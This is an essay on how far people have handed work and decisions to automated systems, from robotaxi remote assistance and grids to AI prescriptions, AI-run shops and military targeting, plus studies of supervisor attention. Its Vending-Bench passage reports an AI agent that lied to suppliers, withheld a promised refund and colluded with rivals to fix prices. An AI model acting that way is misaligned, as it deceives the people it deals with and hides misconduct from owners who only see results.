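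Driverless taxis have to cope with the traffic and pedestrians that metro engineers keep off the tracks. The largest American fleet belongs to Waymo, a sister company of Google. DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) put it at 4,000 cars in October and reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. In China, Pony AI had 2,768 vehicles and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its competitor WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in July, and Baidu's Apollo Go service covered 30 cities by October, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026).

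All these companies have removed the driver from at least some of their cars, but they still employ people to help the cars from a distance. In February 2026 Senator Markey's office asked seven American companies how this works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise a truck, which will follow the advice only if it can do so safely. Most of the others described something similar. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour.

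Waymo's assistants respond to requests rather than watching particular cars. When a car's software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request to an available assistant with the right training. The assistant might check whether a passenger has left the seats dirty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps control in the meantime and can reject the suggestion. Waymo wrote in its reply to the senator that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

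This arrangement does not clearly match any of the three levels of human control, because a person steps in only when the software sends a request. The company therefore depends on the software to detect when a person is needed.

The kind of help that cars need has changed as the software has improved. Motional, another of the seven companies, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote assistance in 2022. After it improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles, the figure fell to about 6%. This shows that engineers can turn a common exception into routine driving, which leaves the assistants with a different set of exceptions. Motional gave shares and not totals, so we can't tell how much less help its cars need.

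### How many people a driverless fleet needs

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Some cars are always parked or under repair, so each assistant serves fewer than 43 cars on the road, but Waymo does not disclose the exact number.

Waymo's cars provided about 400,000 rides and drove about 4 million miles a week. Seventy remote assistants were on duty at all times, which adds up to 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. At an average of 20 miles an hour, human drivers would have needed 200,000 hours to cover the same distance, or half an hour per ride. Remote assistance took about 6% as much time as driving would have.

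Waymo's driverless cars still need mechanics, electricians, security guards and people who get the cars ready for passengers. Waymo did not tell the senator how many people do these jobs, but wrote that remote assistants are a relatively small part of the staff who support the fleet. The table below uses an assumed 10 hours of such work a week for each driverless car and 3 hours for a car with a driver, because drivers do some of the cleaning and refuelling.

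| Work for 3,000 cars | Hours a week with human drivers | Hours a week without drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 200,000 | None |
| Remote assistance | None | 11,760 |
| Cleaning, charging, repair and security | 9,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 209,000 | 41,760 |
| Full-time workers per 100 cars | 174 | 35 |

On these assumptions, the driverless fleet needs a fifth of the labour of a human-driven one, but the result depends heavily on upkeep. At 5 hours of upkeep per car, the fleet would need 22 workers per 100 cars, and at 20 hours it would need 60. Human drivers might also drive fewer miles without a passenger. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. If human drivers could serve the same passengers with a quarter fewer miles, the driverless fleet would need 26%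 of their labour instead of 20%.

Upkeep, such as cleaning the seats, makes up 72% of the remaining work in the table, and remote assistance makes up the other 28%. So even a car that never needed remote advice would leave most of the remaining jobs in place.

The count also leaves out engineers and head-office staff, who are a large expense while fleets are small. Huxiu reports that Pony's latest cars now cover their own costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but not the cost of research at headquarters or of starting up in new cities. The company as a whole still loses money.

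Larger fleets can spread the engineers' work over more cars, but they need more remote assistance as requests increase. At February's ratio of assistants to cars, Waymo would need about 470 assistants on duty for 20,000 cars. It expects to need fewer because requests per mile keep falling. To manage with the 70 assistants it had in February, it would have to cut the assistance each car needs by 85%.

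### When the remote assistants fell behind

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled in traffic lanes or at junctions where the traffic lights were out. That figure may count stops rather than separate cars, because Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had just over 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area the following September, after months of growth (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

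Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes also sent a request for an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many cars did this at once that the requests backed up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

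A company with enough remote assistants to help driverless cars that get confused one at a time can quickly fall behind when the same event confuses them all. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes an assistant one minute. Twenty-five assistants can answer 1,500 requests an hour, which is more than enough. If a blackout makes every car send six requests an hour, 6,000 arrive in the first hour and 4,500 go unanswered. A car that sends a new request at the end of that hour has to wait three hours for a reply.

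With no drivers in the cars, someone then had to go out and retrieve one at least 63 times, and police officers, firefighters or other emergency workers moved at least two themselves. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to respond to them, taking almost an hour in one case.

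Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software fault. He is right that the cars did roughly what Waymo designed them to do, but Waymo fixed the problem partly by changing the software. It gave the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Software has to handle more of an emergency alone when a company has fewer people in reserve.

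Extra assistants might not have cleared the streets quickly, either. Stanford CIS, a technology and law centre at Stanford University, noted that some cars were blocking one another, which is hard to sort out if assistants deal with each car separately. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of cars could freeze after an earthquake if they lost contact with their assistants. Waymo wrote in February that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. That plan is good for a single car but harder to carry out on a street full of stalled traffic.

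Baidu's robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan began stopping in the road at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. There were some minor collisions but no injuries, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police blamed a system failure, and a traffic officer said it had affected at least 100 cars (Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026)). One passenger told City News Service that he spent nearly two hours on a ring road with lorries speeding past, and that the help line in the car kept hanging up on him (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*).

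One fault can stop a hundred driverless cars at the same moment, which would never happen with human drivers. After an outage at Baidu, China suspended new licences for cars with this level of automation, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also applied to Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not failed.

### Electricity grids

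Automatic equipment handles the fastest responses on an electricity grid, while people make many of the slower decisions. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so when a large power station fails, other generators and batteries automatically raise their output within seconds. Control software then sends power stations new output targets. Protective switches cut off a damaged line in a fraction of a second.

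People in control rooms work on a scale of minutes to days. Using software, they schedule power stations for the next day, keep enough generating capacity in reserve and approve repairs that take a line out of service. In a severe shortage, they decide which districts lose power. Remote control has replaced most substation attendants, but crews still have to go out to change a broken transformer.

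The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how a power grid depends on both automation and staff. Voltage rose too high, and automatic protection disconnected one power plant after another. The whole mainland grid of both countries collapsed in well under a minute, too fast for anyone in a control room to stop it. Staff took until the early hours of the next morning to restore the grid. They started up hydroelectric plants, drew power from France and Morocco, and reconnected the network piece by piece, checking that supply and demand stayed in balance.

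Blackouts like this are rare, so staff get little real practice at the task they are most needed for. Companies partly make up for this by training staff on simulators, which they must pay for even in the many years when nothing goes wrong.

Automation on the grid does work that people used to do, as well as work they never did, such as disconnecting a faulty line in a tenth of a second. It allowed the grid to become larger and more tightly connected than people could have managed by hand, and people now depend on the machines at least as much as the machines depend on them.

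### Data-centre cooling

Google handed control of cooling in its data centres to AI in stages. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a model to recommend settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers, which cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Staff had to check and carry out each recommendation. They found this took too much effort, so in 2018 Google let the AI control the equipment directly.

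Every five minutes, the AI system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the best settings that met the safety limits. It excluded actions it was too uncertain about. The data centre's own control system then checked the instructions before carrying them out. Staff could switch back to the older automatic controls at any time. The average energy saving rose from 12% at the start to about 30% after some months.

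This gave the AI independence in its decisions, since nobody approved its settings beforehand, but the decisions were easy to reverse and people had set the limits. It removed very little labour, because staff had only adjusted the settings now and then, and the AI could not replace a worn pump or mend a leak. Google gained mainly from lower electricity bills.

The task has become harder since then because AI chips produce much more heat. According to Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, air cooling alone is impractical above roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack of computers, a level that is now common, so data centres are turning to liquid cooling. Power use also swings rapidly as thousands of chips start and stop work together. Cruzes proposes that AI agents manage cooling, networks and energy together, testing each action in a simulation of the site before carrying it out.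 People would still set the policies and physical limits. DeepMind's system already worked within similar limits, though it managed only the cooling.

### Factories that run in the dark

Some factories run for whole shifts with nobody on the production floor, so their owners can turn off the lights. The best-known belongs to Fanuc, a Japanese company whose robots have built other robots since 2001, running unattended for up to 30 days at a time. More commonly, workers at a machine shop prepare everything during the day, and the machines run unattended overnight.

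How long a machine shop can run unattended depends on how well workers prepare it. If they load 30 blocks of metal and the machine takes 20 minutes to cut each one, it will run out of metal after 10 hours. Loading 60 blocks would keep it going for 20 hours, but only if the cutting tools stayed sharp and workers had made room for the finished parts. The owner no longer needs a night shift, but the day shift has more loading, inspection and maintenance to do.

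Unstaffed production works best when every part is the same and arrives in exactly the same position. Car assembly is much less uniform because it involves flexible cables, soft trim and many versions of each model. Tesla tried to automate much of the assembly of its Model 3 and fell far behind schedule. In 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "humans are underrated" and admitted that excessive automation had been a mistake.

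Factories without staff are still rare. The International Federation of Robotics counted about one industrial robot for every ten manufacturing workers in South Korea in 2023, the highest ratio of any country. Robots have improved since Tesla's attempt, and better AI should help them handle parts that vary. But an owner still needs a strong reason to automate a job that a person can learn in an afternoon.

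### Why the last jobs remain

The metros, taxis and factories mostly support a common view that automation shifts people's work from operating machines to handling exceptions and maintaining the machines. The grid and the cooling system fit this view less well, because much of the automation there does work that people had never done or had done only occasionally.

The last jobs left to people are hard to automate partly because they vary so much. A remote assistant for driverless cars may deal with a dirty seat, a road closure and a police officer within an hour. Engineers can automate the most common of these jobs, as Motional did with obstacles, but each later improvement applies to a smaller share of the work.

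Companies also have less to gain from removing the last workers than from removing the first. If labour costs $20 an hour, human drivers for Waymo's February fleet would cost about $208 million a year. The remote assistants would cost about $12 million, and probably less, since half of them work in the Philippines. Avoiding the cost of drivers justified a great deal of research spending, but replacing the assistants could cost more than it saves, especially if they occasionally keep a car from blocking a fire engine.

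This calculation changes as fleets grow. If Waymo had 100 times as many cars and each needed as much assistance as before, the assistants would cost $1.2 billion a year, and a company could afford to spend heavily on replacing them. Upkeep would cost more than $3 billion, at the 10 hours per car assumed earlier. The company would then have the most to gain from automating depot work, which requires machines that can clean a seat, change a tyre and plug in a cable.

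## Decisions handed to AI in medicine, business and war

Software can make decisions without human approval, even in services where people still do most of the work. Prescriptions, shop orders and air strikes show how far people have handed over this authority in fields where mistakes have very different consequences.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Since October 2026, adults in Utah have been able to get a first prescription for acne from an AI app called Nolla Derm. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and within about 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). State rules normally leave prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such a rule for one company for a limited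 time, and did so for the app's maker, Nolla Health.

The AI has few choices. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer to a doctor anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

The pilot withdraws doctors' approval in three stages.

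| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Shortest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | None stated |

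To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written permission from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives shorter intervals between reviews than the company does, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third, but the state's account matches the company's.

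The biggest change is from stage 1 to stage 2. In stage 1, a prescription takes effect only after two people agree to it. In stage 2, it takes effect immediately, so a patient may have used the wrong cream for a week before a doctor sees the case. The doctor can still tell the patient to stop, which usually undoes most of the harm from a skin treatment.

The first two stages include too few patients to reveal rare dangers. If one patient in 50 had a serious reaction, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients. At a rate of one in 200, there would be an 8% chance of seeing none among 500. Serious reactions to these creams are probably rarer than that, so the pilot's safety depends more on the short list of medicines than on how many patients have used them without trouble.

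Doctors who review the monthly sample in stage 3 are likely to catch a repeated fault but will probably miss an isolated one. A single wrong prescription has a 10% chance of landing in the sample. If the AI makes the same mistake 22 times in a month, a doctor has a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

Nolla has not published results from the pilot. In earlier use, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, slightly above the 95% it now needs, according to a company figure reported in ASCO AI in Oncology.

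### What doctors made of AI refills

In an older Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, from a list of 191 drugs that includes psychiatric medicines and birth control. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when doctors still reviewed every case.

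The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review a recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When that doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors agreed with 97% of the recommendations. At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for about 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would not immediately agree with about 65 of those, and neither doctor would agree with about 22.

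A company could pass or fail a 95% test like Nolla's depending on which of these figures the state used. The 97% figure is higher because the second doctor saw only the cases where the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. All the doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

The AI declined to renew prescriptions in 28% of cases. When it referred a case to a doctor on clinical grounds, the doctor judged the referral overly cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases to doctors, but each referral still takes the time of a doctor the company employs.

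The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, mentions no serious safety incidents. But outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the AI refill pilot. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the board's head, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news. The state refused to suspend it, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every refill, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That was a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it will not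 apply once the AI can send refills straight to pharmacists. In July, the company expected to take that step soon.

The state has since made it harder for the pilot to leave its first phase. It now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines instead of 250 in total, so a good record with one group no longer counts towards another. The state also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital (a sedative used for headaches) and flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats).

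### Whether doctors could take prescribing back

Under Utah's rules for its acne pilot, a severe adverse event or critical system failure must be reported to state regulators within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription. The state can also end a pilot at any time.

This is easy with a few hundred patients. Suppose the service grew to 10,000 prescriptions a month and a review took five minutes. Checking a 10% sample would take about 83 hours a month, or half of one doctor's time. Going back to two doctors for every prescription would take nearly 1,700 hours, the work of about ten doctors. Unless the company kept those doctors available, it would have to close the service until it found them. A pause would do little harm to people with mild acne, who can see a doctor instead. It would do more harm if thousands of patients with chronic illnesses had come to rely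 on the AI for refills.

Every prescription in both pilots still carries a doctor's name, even when that doctor has not seen the case. Companies must carry insurance or set aside their own money for claims, and may not use their terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. But Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. She said this is mostly because nobody has asked them to.

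### Shops run by AI agents

Businesses can hand decisions to AI without asking a regulator. In spring 2025 Anthropic let its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the company's messaging system. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, supplied the people who restocked the fridge.

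Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let customers talk it into discounts, and told some to send payment to an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. At the end of March, it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

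The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, went much better. Newer models ran the shop with proper records of stock and customers, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic found that it helped a great deal to make the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a request. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped less, because that agent approved most requests for lenient treatment. People still carried the goods and sometimes had to step in when the agents' dealings with customers became awkward. When the Wall Street Journal tried a version in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and the shop ended more than $1,000 in debt.

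Andon Labs also runs a simulated version with no staff to persuade. In the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 in cash and stock at the end, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its results varied widely. In one run it mistakenly treated a delivery as having arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

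Later models have been far more profitable. In a harder version that simulates a full year, again starting with $500, Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, earned some of its money dishonestly. It promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it, lied to suppliers to get lower prices, and, in a version with competing machines, arranged with its rivals to fix prices. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have seen nothing wrong. This is a small example of what Christiano feared from AI that pursues goals people can measure.

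### Choosing targets in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has raised the question of human approval when lives are at stake. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

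Maven is a decision support system, which analyses information and recommends actions to people. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) explains how such systems work through the example of MetaConstellation, another Palantir product. MetaConstellation combines data from satellites, radar, other sensors and social media. Some models search the images for vehicles and buildings, while others search text for clues about an enemy's location and plans. Staff can set rules for when the software alerts them, and can ask it questions in plain English.

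These steps can speed up the analysis without making the underlying information more accurate. If a database wrongly lists a building as military, the software may pass the error on. Press reports citing American officials blame the Minab strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because software can work as designed on information that is years old. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders can't yet tell how much the software contributed.

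The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A human decision is worth much less if the person making it has no time to look at the evidence. If a single officer had approved a thousand strikes in 24 hours without a break, he or she would have had about 86 seconds per target. Twenty officers dividing the approvals and working at the same time, also without a break, would each have had nearly half an hour per target.

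Armed forces prepare many of their targets months before a war, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent on each one. But those targets need to be checked again before an attack, and a fast campaign leaves little time for that.

In a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, Israeli intelligence officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant in Gaza, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that the system was a database and that analysts examined every target independently. If the officers were right, humans formally approved the targets, but the software had made nearly all of the judgement.

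Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough, among the dangers of decision support. They also mention that the way software presents a choice can influence the person making it. An officer who sees a ranked list of targets may consider which to strike first without questioning whether they all belong on the list.

### Weapons that find their own targets

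Weapons that attack without a person approving the particular target existed before the recent advances in AI. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone. Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect air-defence radars, and it circles until someone switches on a radar, then dives into the radar. An American anti-ship missile can compare the vessels it finds with stored profiles and choose the most valuable.

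The New York Times reported in August 2026 that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three Ukrainian civilians. Sparrow doubts that the drone was fully autonomous. It recognised propane tanks at a petrol station and flew into them, but people had decided to attack gas tanks, picked the station and launched the drone towards it. He thinks it was new that Russia had used such a weapon, that it ran on a widely available Nvidia chip, and that it had reportedly killed civilians. Many other groups could use the same chip to build something similar.

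Disagreements like this one are partly about what counts as choosing a target. Wood and colleagues distinguish weapons that act alone throughout an attack from drones that use AI only for the last part of the flight. Sparrow describes some Ukrainian drones of the second kind. A person designates a soldier or a tank, and the drone keeps chasing it even if jamming cuts the radio link.

People can keep some authority over an autonomous weapon by limiting what it may attack, much as Utah limits Nolla's AI to a list of creams. This works well when everything in the permitted class is much the same. For example, nearly any air-defence radar switched on in enemy territory during a war is a military target. It works less well for petrol stations, because soldiers may be filling their trucks there or a family may be buying fuel, and software that recognises only the fuel tanks cannot tell which.

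### Why some decisions moved and others did not

The four kinds of decision differ in how serious mistakes are, how fast someone must act, whether anyone can undo the result, and who takes the blame.

| Decision | Usual cost of a mistake | Time available | Can people undo it? | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing acne cream | A rash, or weeks of poor treatment | Days | Mostly, by stopping the cream | The company and the doctor named on the prescription |
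| Ordering stock for an office shop | Tens of dollars | Hours or days | Often, by returning or reselling it | The company that runs the shop |
| Striking a building that software recommends | Lives | Often days, but minutes in a fast campaign | No | Commanders, who may dispute the software's part with its maker |
| Attacking a radar that switches on | Equipment and lives | Seconds or minutes | No | The commander who ordered the launch |

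The amount of harm an error could do, and how easily it could be undone, explain the first two rows well. Anthropic could hand a whole shop to an unreliable agent because the worst likely result was a loss of hundreds of dollars. Utah's AI office openly follows the same reasoning and is less willing to test a use of AI if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. The cost rule for dropping a human check also predicts this pattern.

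Armed forces let weapons select targets decades before any state let AI prescribe a low-risk medicine such as a cream, although on that reasoning weapons should have come last. Speed is part of the reason, because a radar may be on for only a few minutes and a jammed drone can't receive permission from an operator. But a school building doesn't move, and when commanders have little time to check a fixed target, it is usually because they have chosen to strike many targets at once.

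The best single explanation is probably who bears the loss. The people who died in Minab had no say in how carefully the target was checked, while the attacking force gained from moving quickly. In the earlier example, a wholesaler that bore only 30% of the loss from its mistakes dropped a check that was worth keeping. An army may bear a far smaller share when it kills civilians in an enemy country. Utah puts more of the loss on the company by leaving patients free to sue and requiring the company to have the means to pay.

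Armed forces that kill civilians can lose allies, anger the public and sometimes face prosecution, but they are much more careful with weapons that might hit their own side. A commander who would let a drone hunt for radars over enemy territory might well insist on approving every shot it took near friendly troops, even with the same software.

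## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

A person can approve every action an automated system takes and still control very little of what it does. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this gets more likely as machines improve. Engineers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to an operator. That usually includes taking over when something goes wrong, which is the hardest part, and the operator no longer gets practice from doing the routine work.

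Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. She argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. People who ran plants by hand also came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency has no time for that. The automated plants of 1983 relied on supervisors who had once run them manually, and she doubted that later generations would have the same skills.

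Bainbridge thought that checking the machine was an "impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure those decisions are right. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators rarely see a real fault to learn from, but the training budgets for these systems are also the easiest to cut.

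### Attention and automation bias

Bainbridge drew on experiments by Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and 25% in the second. She concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

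Automation bias is a separate problem from tiredness. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that usually warned them of problems. When the aid gave no warning, the students using it missed about 41% of the problems, even though their instruments showed them, while students without an aid missed about 3%. Professionals make similar mistakes. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly reduce this effect.

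People supervise automated systems less well when the systems are steadily reliable. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks. They noticed about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when it varied. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found something similar among 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. According to Harvard's D3 Institute, recruiters with lower-quality AI were less likely to pick its recommended candidate automatically. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* lists using worse software among the ways organisations might respond, though few employers will buy it just to keep their staff attentive.

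Other research has found that people sometimes rely on AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review in which this mistake was more common than relying on AI too much, and a study of judges who ignored helpful recommendations about bail. The two sets of results are compatible if the kind of work affects how much people rely on AI. A judge deciding one case has an opinion to compare with the computer's recommendation, but someone approving the two-hundredth routine action of the day probably doesn't.

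Working in a team may not help much either. In two experiments, *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* found that people treated AI advice as evidence about the right answer much as they treated human advice. They felt more pressure to fit in with human advisers than with AI advisers when both were equally accurate, but not when accuracy varied. The experiments tested how people take advice, not whether a team would notice that its AI was failing.

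### Whether doctors lose skill

Colonoscopy provides the best test of whether professionals get worse at work that AI helps them with. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI, they switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared unaided procedures from the three months before AI was introduced (795) and the three months after (648).

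The share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for both. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the season, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could also explain the result.

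*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted procedures that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that tracks the adenoma rate but is not identical to it.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
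|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with little experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' results improved while they had AI and returned to their earlier level once it was removed. Some of them performed very few procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any point.

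The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also had no measurable benefit for those doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it. And the Norwegians went back to working unaided all the time, which could have restored any lost habits, while the Polish doctors kept alternating between days with AI and days without. Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. If the Polish result is real, they seem more likely to have looked less carefully.

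### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic has data on far more supervisors, though they supervise software rather than patients. Its Claude Code agent writes and runs programs on a user's computer, and until August 2026 it asked permission for each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

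Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks that people stop approving each step as they gain experience and instead watch for trouble. The figures don't show whether users step in at the right moments. About a third of interruptions added missing information or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

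In August, Anthropic replaced most permission requests in Claude Code with an automated check that blocks actions it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the decision. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it changed one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

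Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so people working on real projects might well read more carefully. In ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission requests. Nearly all requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If one in 1,000 requests were dangerous, a user who approved everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time and would get almost no feedback that reading was worthwhile. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work, so they are evidently reading the plans, although some may have rejected them because they changed their minds.

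### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

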